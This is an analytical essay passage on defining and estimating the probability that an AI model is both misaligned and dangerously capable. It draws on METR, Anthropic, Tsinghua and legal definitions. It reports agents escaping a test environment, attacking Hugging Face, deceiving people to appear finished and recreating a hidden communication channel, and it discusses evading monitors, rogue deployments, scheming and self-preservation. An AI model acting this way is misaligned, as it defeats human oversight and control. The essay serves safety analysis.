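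Harmful propensity is a broader condition than misalignment (M). Misalignment is the more common concern, but a person could also give a system this propensity by designing or instructing it to undermine control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control over AI. A model that followed such instructions would have a harmful propensity even though it did what its user wanted.

The enabling environment consists of how critical the surrounding systems are, what access the model has, and what it is permitted to do. A model with access to cloud computing could create new resources for itself or smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), while a customer-service chatbot has far fewer such opportunities. Safety researchers call access and permissions "affordances." An analyst who judges the whole system, as the chemical-plant example suggested,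 has already included them in C. On that reading, the report's capability and environment factors together make up C, and most of its propensity factor is M.

The authors were summarising evidence and attach no probability to any of the factors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, uses a similar division. It recommends assessing the capabilities that could undermine control and, separately, how often and why AI systems use them. Propensity is then a rate, which would suit a probabilistic assessment better than a label of aligned or misaligned.

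In September 2026 Bengio applied the three-part version to that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body set up by the UN General Assembly, said the attack had brought together a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The statement appears in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for the panel's first brief.

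If all three conditions were met and no catastrophe followed, the conditions are weaker than they sound. Bengio's capability condition requires only that the agents be able to pursue the goal they had, which was mainly to fool a benchmark's scorer. Dangerous capability requires that they be able to complete a route to catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack clearly meets Bengio's condition but may not meet the stricter one. If agents counted as dangerously capable whenever they could do the bad thing they did, the definition would include the incidents that the capability threshold is meant to exclude. The panel's brief distinguishes what happened from what more capable agents might do, and it does not predict a severe loss of control.

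### Small and robust rogue deployments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the closest thing to a risk assessment built around a joint condition. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one on all four. It assessed the companies' internal use of AI from 16 February to 16 March, rather than a single model at its release.

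METR considered the possibility of a rogue deployment, one that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation. Means covers the harmful actions agents could take, motive covers whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards. Anthropic used the same framing in its February 2026 risk report, according to a later Tsinghua University paper on loss of control.

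To assess means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Assessments of capability date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, described agents as reliably failing on longer tasks.

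METR based its assessment of motive mostly on real incidents and on cheating in its own tests, and put little weight on benchmarks of propensity or staged demonstrations of misalignment. It rated incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it did to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Most of this evidence would therefore fall short of M as Carlsmith defines it, though it would count under a broader definition that included any knowing breach of what users want.

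The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models still had to reason in written language to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read their reasoning was likely to work. Real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but a METR researcher who played the role of a misaligned model inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If those monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately.

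METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected the robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

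Motive corresponds to M, and means is the core of C. The two verdicts in effect use different capability thresholds. In early 2026, agents at the leading companies plausibly met both conditions if the threshold was being able to start a small rogue deployment, but not if it was being able to keep one going while the company tried hard to stop it. A yes-or-no definition therefore gives opposite answers about the same agents, depending on the level of harm the analyst chooses.

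Opportunity is harder to place, because access and permissions fit into C but monitoring does not. Monitoring resembles a reactor's containment, which doesn't affect whether an accident counts as core damage. By the same reasoning, an analyst would count a misaligned and dangerously capable model even under good monitoring, and would include the chance that monitoring stops it in the conversion factor. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between misalignment and loss of control, since developers can still control a misaligned system if their safety measures are strong enough.

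METR judged plausibility but did not estimate a probability or the number of agents that met its conditions. The companies also had some influence over the evidence. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information. They could also redact details, and METR flagged redactions only if it thought the details were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central. It stands by its findings, and the companies had no right to approve the public report.

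### Scoring the conditions

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat each condition as a matter of degree in the Tsinghua paper *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published in November. They set out to predict which models would fail in long simulated tasks, using tests of the models' separate tendencies and abilities that take fewer resources to run. They took the idea of combining several conditions from criminology and psychology, where some theories explain harmful conduct by motivation, ability and weak control occurring together.

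Huang and colleagues' three factors are misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They split these into 13 aspects and measured them with 29 tasks, most drawn or adapted from existing benchmarks.

- Motive has five aspects: curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, a bias in favour of AI, and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. One self-preservation test takes dilemmas that a model answers the same way every time, adds a threat to the model's survival to its usual answer, and measures how often it switches.
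- Capability covers autonomy, hacking, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Its tasks run from multiple-choice questions to writing a working exploit and carrying out the steps of self-replication.
- Evasion covers awareness of the situation, hiding one's abilities in tests, deception, persuasion and direct sabotage of monitors. In one task the model has just done something suspicious, such as deleting a script, and has to explain it to another model acting as a monitor.

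Every task yields a score between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues average the tasks within each aspect, and then the aspects within each factor, to get M, C and E. The loss-of-control (LoC) score is the product:

LoC = M × C × E

Multiplying the scores for motive, capability and evasion reflects the idea that all three must be present, because a model that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. But a product also lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another, which a threshold does not. For example, suppose two models each score 0.6 on evasion. The first scores 0.2 on motive and 0.9 on capability, and the second scores 0.6 on motive and 0.3 on capability. Both products are 0.108, but only the first model would count if the capability score had to be above 0.5.

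Averaging can also hide a dangerously high score on a single capability. A model with a perfect hacking score and 0.2 on each of the other two capability aspects would average below 0.5, even though hacking might be the only ability it needs to cause a catastrophe.

Overall scores for 13 leading models ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. These scores are not the probability that a deployment will go wrong. The motive score is also broader than M. Sycophancy and pro-AI bias were the highest motive aspects for most models, and one of the two curiosity tasks measures how often a model asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, which many developers would want it to do.

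Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts anything by building 20 scenarios with 20 variants each, for a total of 400 cases. Each scenario combined one aspect from each factor. In one, an agent short of memory on a shared computer could kill a competing program and pass this off as routine maintenance. The agents worked in sealed environments with real tools, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 monitored them. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and escaped detection.

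The correlation between a model's overall score and its average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation between models. This figure is imprecise because it is based on only 13 models, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the models also come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so they are not fully independent. The score was worse at predicting which scenarios each model would fail. That correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation, and it ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 across the four types of scenario.

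Capability alone did not explain the failures, which is the more useful finding for the joint state. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, and Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to evasion. They also tried to change motive while leaving capability nearly unchanged. After they retrained Qwen3.5-27B on its three worst motive aspects, its failure rate fell from 32 to 25 per cent, while its average on five general benchmarks fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. This is some evidence that misalignment and capability can change separately in practice, at least in one mid-sized model.

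Some of the simulated scenarios push the agent hard towards the behaviour they are supposed to detect, and a high correlation can't fix that problem. In one published example, the agent's standing instructions tell it to copy malicious code to a hidden folder before deleting the original, and the agent does so. This looks at least as much like obedience to a bad operator as like a misaligned motive. If a model's willingness to go along with harmful prompts raises both its component scores and its failure rate, the two will correlate even if neither is much evidence of what the model would do unprompted.

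Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score on contained simulations and that more realistic ones are needed. Real losses of control aren't available for comparison, and waiting for them would defeat the score's purpose. They also leave open how the three factors interact over a long task.

Uuk and colleagues were more cautious about this kind of evidence a month earlier. They rated 19 studies of eight properties linked to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation, on whether each study measured what it claimed to and whether its results would carry over to real use. No study did well on the second criterion. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" from current evidence, a rating of the evidence's quality rather than the event's likelihood. For the most dangerous properties, they suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to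 run a fully realistic test.

The two papers also disagree about situational awareness. Huang and colleagues found it high, averaging 0.71 across models, while Uuk and colleagues rated it "weakly implausible" because the balance of evidence, including the methodologically strongest study, was against it. Two studies found signs of it but could not separate self-knowledge from memorised text. The age of the systems may partly explain the difference, since Uuk and colleagues covered those released up to mid-2025. They did not model how their eight properties combine. In 2025, *The Loss of Control Playbook* listed as an open question which combinations of capabilities and propensities add up to more than the sum of their parts. Multiplying three averages is one answer, but it has been only lightly tested so far.

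### Reportable incidents in California and New York

Lawmakers have also written paired conditions that apply to events. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, but one requires no actual harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts deception in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

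Deceiving the developer is evidence of misalignment. The increase in catastrophic risk partly serves as a test of capability, because a clumsy lie from a weak model would hardly demonstrate such an increase. The law describes catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. But the law sets no level of capability, and risk could rise for other reasons, such as a newly discovered gap in the company's monitoring.

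New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covers a wider range of misbehaviour. A model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested could count as a safety incident, even if the developer was not deceived. The event counts only if it provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

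Both definitions depend on somebody noticing suspicious behaviour, so a misaligned and dangerously capable model that has done nothing suspicious is in the joint state but generates no report. California's deception clause also seems to exclude some serious misbehaviour, because it applies only where there is deception. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in the Mythos 5 break-in, for example. Counts of reported incidents would therefore be an incomplete record of how often the joint state occurs.

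### The conditions compared

The entries below are for the conditions as their authors wrote them, with the RAISE Act in its June 2025 version.

| Definition | Misalignment condition | Capability condition | Third condition | Yes-or-no or degree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Seeks power in unintended ways because of faulty objectives | Advanced ability at tasks that bring power, planning, and strategic awareness | Deployment, with inputs that trigger the behaviour | Yes-or-no, though Carlsmith accepts that the properties come in degrees |
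| Shevlane and colleagues | Propensity to cause extreme harm; the deployment rule assumes it | Capabilities sufficient for extreme harm | None; misuse can take the place of misalignment | Degree in testing, yes-or-no in the deployment rule |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Propensity to use capabilities harmfully, from misalignment or human direction | Sufficient to undermine human control | An environment that gives access and opportunity | Yes-or-no in form, with no agreed threshold |
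| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (Bengio's statement) | A misaligned goal | Able to pursue that goal | An environment that allows it | Yes-or-no |
| METR | Motive: might attempt harmful actions | Means: able to start a rogue deployment, or to make it robust | Opportunity: could succeed despite safeguards | A judgement of plausibility at several levels of robustness |
| Huang and colleagues | Average score on five motive aspects | Average score on autonomy, hacking and CBRN threats | Average score on evading monitors | Degree, from 0 to 1, multiplied together |
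| SB 53 (deception clause) | Deceives the developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None directly; the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Happens outside a test designed to elicit it | Yes-or-no |
| RAISE Act (autonomous behaviour) | Acts autonomously, other than at a user's request | None directly; the event must be evidence of increased risk of critical harm | None | Yes-or-no |

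## Deciding which misalignment and which capabilities count

To count joint states, an analyst must be able to decide whether a deployed model qualifies. Most advanced models misbehave occasionally, and most have some skill that would be useful in an attack, so nearly all of them would meet loose conditions. Strict conditions create a less obvious problem, because a strict definition of misalignment often implicitly requires some capability.

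### Anthropic's definition of misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, contains the most detailed recent definition. Anthropic wrote it as part of an argument about how much catastrophic harm its models might cause through misalignment, after allowing for safeguards. It defines misalignment as a "latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context. A computation has to meet two conditions to be misaligned:

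- A reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave.
- It influences the model's output, or plausibly could.

The reasonable person is imaginary, and full understanding might require tools for reading a model's inner workings that nobody has built yet. A computation can also be misaligned without this showing in the model's behaviour. Scheming, which means secretly working towards a goal that the model's overseers would reject, counts even if it happens within one forward pass (a single run through the network) and the resulting text looks harmless. The definition therefore covers hidden failures, but nobody can apply it directly, so analysts have to infer misalignment from tests, incidents and whatever researchers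 can see inside the model.

Anthropic's definition applies to computations, whereas M is a disposition of a model. Suppose a model performs a billion computations a day and one in a million is misaligned (both figures are invented). It will produce about a thousand misaligned computations every day. If a single misaligned computation were enough to meet the misalignment condition, nearly every advanced model would meet it, and the count of joint states would be little more than a count of capable models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the report on the forum LessWrong, lists the probability of known misalignment in Anthropic's models as high because people have already observed examples.

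Anthropic narrows the definition with qualifiers, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long newsletter review, paraphrases. These three matter most for counting:

- **Coherent** misalignment serves some goal or set of preferences that people would not want the model to have.
- **Pervasive** misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so it ought to appear during training or testing. If it occurs only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss, it is context-dependent.
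- **Severe** misalignment could contribute to one of eight priority routes to harm. These include holding back effort on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, escaping onto outside computers and undermining decisions in major governments.

Mowshowitz likes the basic definition but would change two things. First, he would have it refer to any developer's statement of intended behaviour, not only Anthropic's constitution. An analyst comparing companies would need that change. Second, he would add the condition that the reasonable person finds the computation unjustified on reflection, because a model may have good reasons to break a rule, and sometimes every available option breaks one.

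The objection to "pervasive" is more serious. A model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain. It would then behave badly on only a few inputs, but those would be the ones that matter most. Mowshowitz thinks context-dependent misalignment might even be more dangerous than the pervasive kind.

Anthropic was less worried in its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* on the model Claude Mythos Preview. It saw no reason to expect misalignment of this sort to be strategic, covert or consistent across contexts. It accepted that some contexts might both reliably trigger a bad action and offer a good opportunity for harm, though it expected such coincidences to be rare. That may be right for current models, but it is a claim about how often narrow misalignment leads to catastrophe, so it belongs in the conversion factor. An analyst who required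 misalignment to be pervasive would exclude a model that misbehaves only when it can do the most damage.

Anthropic's exclusion of honest mistakes has also drawn criticism. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares points out that a model that is careless when starting up other agents or training a new model could create a misaligned system without being misaligned itself. The exclusion matters little when counting states that combine misalignment with dangerous capability. The new system still counts once somebody deploys it, if it is also dangerously capable, and the careless model is an earlier cause, like the mediocre models that pass on bad habits.

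### Misalignment that already includes capability

One of Anthropic's eight routes is planting backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in code, which future misaligned models could exploit. A model that can't write working code can't plant a backdoor, whatever its inclinations. Read literally, the definition of "severe" doesn't count that model's misalignment for this route, because the misalignment couldn't contribute to it. Scheming also requires ability, because a model has to recognise that people are watching it, plan how to evade them and keep its account consistent. Coherence requires some ability too, since a model must hold on to a goal long enough to act on it.

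An analyst can then easily count the same ability twice. Imagine 1,000 deployed models, of which 200 are misaligned, meaning inclined to act against people's intentions. Of the 1,000, 250 can plan well enough to scheme, and only 100 models, all among those 250, are dangerously capable. Assume that misalignment is unrelated to ability, and that every misaligned model able to scheme does so. Then 50 of the 200 misaligned models, or a quarter, scheme. Twenty of the 200, or a tenth, are dangerously capable, and all 20 are schemers.

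An analyst who knows only that 5 per cent of models scheme and 10 per cent are dangerously capable might multiply these figures and get 0.5 per cent, or 5 models. The true number is 20. The analyst has demanded planning ability twice, as part of scheming and again as part of dangerous capability, and the answer is too low by a factor of four. The right multiplier is the share of schemers that are dangerously capable, which is 20 out of 50:

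P(schemes and C) = P(schemes) × P(C | schemes) = 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02

Anthropic's formula avoids this mistake in principle. As the LessWrong guide explains, for each type of misalignment, the formula multiplies the probability that it occurs by the expected harm if it does and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, which is true but useful only if someone can measure its terms.

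Double counting can return when people judge the parts informally. A model's lack of skill could make severe misalignment look unlikely and then also make the expected harm look small. In its April update, Anthropic separately assessed whether Mythos Preview would attempt harm and whether an attempt would succeed, but both assessments used tests of the model's covert capabilities (its ability to undermine oversight). Using the same evidence twice is acceptable, but the two conclusions are then not independent, and an error in those tests would affect both.

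The alternative is to define M only by what a model is inclined to do. The table compares this capability-free definition with a capability-laden one, such as scheming.

| | Capability-free M | Capability-laden M |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Inclined to get round oversight when it is in the way | Schemes against its overseers |
| Can a weak model meet it? | Yes | No |
| Effect of new skills, with inclinations unchanged | None | More models meet it |
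| P(C given M) | Low while most models are weak | Higher, because M already screens out the weakest models |
| Main difficulty | Includes many trivial cases | Easy to count an ability twice |

Definitions of misalignment that include capability, such as scheming, are closer to what people fear, and evaluators can look for scheming directly. But if a company's count of schemers rises, an analyst can't tell whether its models have worse inclinations or have become better planners, and the two problems need different remedies. A definition that leaves capability out seems better for an end state that already has a separate capability condition.

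Misalignment can't be entirely independent of capability, though. A model with no notion of its own weights can't be inclined to steal them. Evaluators also can't easily tell what a weak model would do with skills it doesn't have. They can partly address this by making the bad action easy, for example by leaving a password in a file and seeing whether the model uses it to reach something off limits. This tests the model's inclination without requiring much hacking ability.

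Severity can stay in the definition if it describes what the model is inclined to do instead of what it is able to do. M would then require that the model would take a step along a route to catastrophe, if it were able to, in some situation that could arise in deployment. This excludes trivial faults without requiring the model to be capable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a similar "if" on the capability side. One of its thresholds is called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", but it is a version of C, because a perfectly aligned system could cross it. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a system crosses it if it could plausibly carry out sabotage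 that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe, "if directed toward this goal".

### Routes instead of an average score

A single capability score would make C easy to apply, but it can hide differences in the abilities that matter. In August, Anthropic's most capable model was Model 2, which it used only internally. Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the AECI, an aggregate index, a lead Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Someone worried about a model sabotaging AI research would care much more about that gap of 12.5 percentage points than about the aggregate. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills because it built Model 2 for internal work.

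A skill is dangerous only as part of a route to some harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. A ladder is everything the actor can use to reach that point, such as expertise, money, materials and access, and AI adds rungs to it. A gate's height reflects how hard the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be.

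Studies in biology show why one added capability may not be enough. In one study that CSIS cites, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus with an advanced model as with the internet alone. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work, since they still had to do the bench work themselves. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so a model can do most of the steps by itself.

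CSIS focuses mostly on what a model adds to a human actor's abilities. In the joint state, the model is the actor, and it may have to hire people, trick them or hack systems to complete any step that requires physical work. That makes some routes to catastrophe much harder for a misaligned model than for a terrorist group using the same model.

These points suggest defining C as a list of routes, each of which requires several abilities together. A model is above the threshold if it has all the abilities for at least one route. Minimal cutsets in a reactor assessment work similarly.

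Take an invented case with two routes and four abilities. To sabotage the safety research on its successor, a model must be good at AI research and at hiding from monitors. To escape and stay free, it must be good at hacking and able to run unaided for weeks. In symbols:

C = (research and hiding) or (hacking and endurance)

Each ability counts as sufficient at a score of 0.7. The table gives the scores of two imaginary models, a generalist and a specialist.

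| Ability | Route | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Sabotage | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Hiding from monitors | Sabotage | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Hacking | Escape | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Running unaided for weeks | Escape | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| **Average** | | **0.78** | **0.54** |
| **Completes a route?** | | **No** | **Yes, escape** |

The generalist has a much higher average than the specialist but is below the threshold, because it falls short on one ability in each route. The specialist is very poor at sabotage but still counts, because it can escape. Moving the cut-off for the average wouldn't help, because any cut-off low enough to include the specialist would also include the generalist.

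A single number can work if it follows the structure of the routes. Each route's score is the model's lowest score among the abilities that route requires, and the model's overall score is its highest route score. The generalist gets 0.60 and the specialist 0.75, which correctly places the generalist below 0.7 and the specialist above it. The generalist needs an improvement of only 0.1 in either hiding or endurance to complete a route, which an analyst would want to know before the next training run.

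Setting a fixed minimum for each capability ignores trade-offs. A model that is exceptionally good at hacking might need less endurance because it could finish sooner, and a model that can't hide its actions might operate where nobody is monitoring it. An analyst can list these variants as separate routes, but the list soon gets long.

A list also covers only the routes that somebody has thought of. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's list of eight dangers. If a company names eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each, its success is weak evidence that it can handle a ninth, because it designed its defences for those eight. Defences that also stopped dangers their designers hadn't considered would be more reassuring. An analyst could apply this by asking a separate team to invent new routes and checking how often a model below the threshold on the old list completes one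 of them.

### How access changes the threshold

The list of routes depends partly on where a model runs. In its April update, Anthropic considered six routes and left out those that depend on outside use, because it had released Mythos Preview to only a small group of customers. A relative threshold depends on such facts, including what the model can access and what obstacles it faces, whereas an absolute threshold depends only on performance on a fixed set of tests.

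Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) use a relative standard in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They describe a future "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control as soon as a catalyst occurs. A system also counts if it could independently acquire whatever it lacks.

Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances, the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, from permissions, its authorisations to use them. An email account is an affordance, and a rule letting the model send messages without approval is a permission. They focus on these external factors because they think researchers don't yet understand well enough how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. They set no capability thresholds and estimate no probabilities.

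The state of vulnerability is close to C with access included. Its two catalysts are misalignment and "pure malfunction", a fault that involves no misalignment. Stix and colleagues think such faults might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem. A catastrophe that began with a malfunction would involve the state of vulnerability but not the joint state, so an analyst who counts joint states needs to estimate malfunctions separately, as with misuse. The state of vulnerability also describes a whole society, whereas the joint state describes a single deployment.

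An absolute threshold is practical because a developer can test a model once, before release, and compare the result with another company's. But it can't distinguish a model that runs a chemical plant's valves from a copy of the same model in a chat window. A relative threshold can, but it requires a new judgement for every deployment. Anthropic had to make that judgement about its own use of Mythos Preview. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the actions on the list, and Anthropic concluded that limited affordances alone could not rule out any route.

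Safeguards need more care than access, because an analyst could easily count the same safeguard twice. One workable rule is to put a safeguard in C if it removes the means of completing a route, and in the conversion factor if it detects or interrupts an attempt. Cutting a server off from the network belongs in C because it removes something the model needs. Monitoring belongs in the conversion factor, like a reactor's containment. Requiring human approval for each action does some of both, so the analyst has to choose one place for it and use that choice throughout.

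### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Someone still has to choose the number, such as the 0.7 in the example. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes two kinds of limit that could help. A capability threshold marks the abilities beyond which a system seems too risky. A risk threshold limits risk directly, in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm.

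Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent continued safe flight no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people care about, but much harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how AI abilities could lead to harm, and use the model to find the abilities at which risk would pass the limit. Those abilities become the capability threshold, which the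 company mainly relies on for its decisions. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

Their method needs an adjustment before it can define C for a count. Suppose a company accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe from a deployment and thinks 1 in 100 of its models is misaligned. It can then tolerate capabilities that would give a misaligned model up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If it later decides that 1 in 10 of its models is misaligned, the tolerable chance falls to 1 in 10,000 and the capability threshold has to come down. Moving the threshold is sensible for a company deciding what to release, but if an analyst did the same, the definition of C would change whenever the estimate of M changed, and counts from different years would not be comparable.

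The analyst can avoid this by defining C only by what a misaligned model could do. For instance, C might begin at the abilities that would give a misaligned model a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe under ordinary safeguards. The acceptable level of risk is then used only later, to decide whether the resulting total is too high.

That 1 in 1,000 is also a conversion factor, and nobody knows how to measure it well. Koessler and colleagues say that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, which seems the most anyone can ask for now. Anthropic admits in its scaling policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Two careful analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same model has crossed it. They should at least publish the threshold they used and say how many models are close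 to it.

### Hard cases

A highly capable model whose only fault is that it flatters its users may well be misaligned by Anthropic's basic definition, and it is above the capability threshold. But counting it would dilute the conversion factor, just as counting weak models does. If severity is defined by inclination, the model is excluded, provided that flattery wouldn't lead it to take a step along any of the listed routes. That condition would be harder to judge if the model advised a government minister.

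Breaking rules to finish a task is a much harder case. In April, Anthropic knew that Mythos Preview sometimes took misaligned actions to complete difficult work. It called this undesirable but did not think it significantly raised the risk of serious harm. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI later disclosed show that this tendency can be nearly harmless in an office but harmful on an open network. Another reason for caution, mentioned in the April update, is that training can reward a narrow and fairly benign fault that then spreads into more dangerous behaviour elsewhere. A capable model that knowingly breaks rules to finish its work should probably count, at least where that work gives it access to something that could contribute to a catastrophe.

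Missing tools are another difficulty. Suppose a model could complete a route with internet access, but its developer hasn't given it any. On a strict reading of relative capability, it is below the threshold. But the documentation may be wrong about what access a model has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins, all involving exercises built by the same outside partner. An analyst who relied on the documentation would have recorded every one of those models as offline, although they had internet access. The threshold should therefore be applied to the access a model really has, including access it has by accident.

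Whether a model counts as dangerously capable also depends on what it could get for itself. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack weren't supposed to have internet access, but according to CSIS they used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of their testing environment, so their hacking ability in effect gave them that access. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might also manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access or permissions. A model that can obtain a tool it lacks should therefore already count as over the threshold. If only a person could supply the tool, and the model can't persuade or deceive that person, the model stays below the threshold until someone supplies it. The analyst then has to check again whenever the model's access changes, and should treat the chance that someone will grant the tool as an earlier step in the chain of events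 leading to catastrophe.

In the last case, two models cross the threshold only together. The generalist in the table is excellent at hacking but can't run unaided for long. With a partner that scores 0.3 on hacking and 0.8 on endurance, it can complete the escape route, although neither model can do so alone. If both are misaligned and able to work together, the analyst should record one joint state for the pair, because recording two would count a single danger twice.

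The partner may not be misaligned. It might keep the generalist running because it believes this is part of its job. In that case, the partner is one of the generalist's affordances, like a rented server, and only the generalist is in the joint state.

Either way, the two must be able to communicate, and developers may not be able to prevent that for long. CSIS describes how OpenAI discovered its agents' shared channel when their activity caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, but the agents recreated the channel within days.

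Testing every combination is impractical, since twenty models already make 190 possible pairs. An analyst can start with models that share files, tools or a supervisor, but this won't catch every dangerous combination. If the two models in a dangerous pair belong to different companies, each company could test its own model thoroughly, correctly find it below the threshold, and have no reason to look further.

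## The probability that a model is both misaligned and dangerously capable

Once an analyst has settled both definitions, the probability of the joint state follows from the ordinary rule for combining two events:

P(M and C) = P(C) × P(M given C)

The probability that a deployed model is both misaligned and dangerously capable is P(C) × P(M given C), where P(C) is the chance that the model is above the capability threshold and P(M given C) is the chance that a model above the threshold is misaligned. Multiplying P(M) by P(C given M) gives the same answer, but starting with capability is usually more practical because the analyst then has to judge the alignment of only the capable models, which may be few. Capability is also easier to test, although a misaligned model might underperform on purpose.

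### When the separate probabilities can be multiplied

Estimating P(M) and P(C) separately and multiplying them is simpler, but it gives the right answer only if misalignment and dangerous capability are independent. Independence means that learning a model is dangerously capable would not change the estimated probability that it is misaligned.

Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 1,000 deployed models, 300 are misaligned and 100 are dangerously capable, so P(M) is 0.3 and P(C) is 0.1. If the two properties are independent, 30 of the 100 capable models are misaligned, and the joint probability is 0.03. But if capable models are misaligned more often than others, and 60 of the 100 are misaligned, the joint probability doubles to 0.06.

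An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can still put limits on the answer:

max(0, P(M) + P(C) − 1) ≤ P(M and C) ≤ min(P(M), P(C))

If 300 of 1,000 models are misaligned and 100 are dangerously capable, the number that are both cannot exceed the size of the smaller group, which is 100. It could be zero, because the two groups add up to only 400. Some overlap is certain only when the groups add up to more than the total number of models. If a loose definition of misalignment took in 950 models, at least 50 of the capable ones would have to be misaligned.

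| Relationship between M and C | P(M given C) | P(M and C) | P(C given M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capable model is misaligned (lower limit) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capable models are misaligned less often | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Capable models are misaligned more often | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
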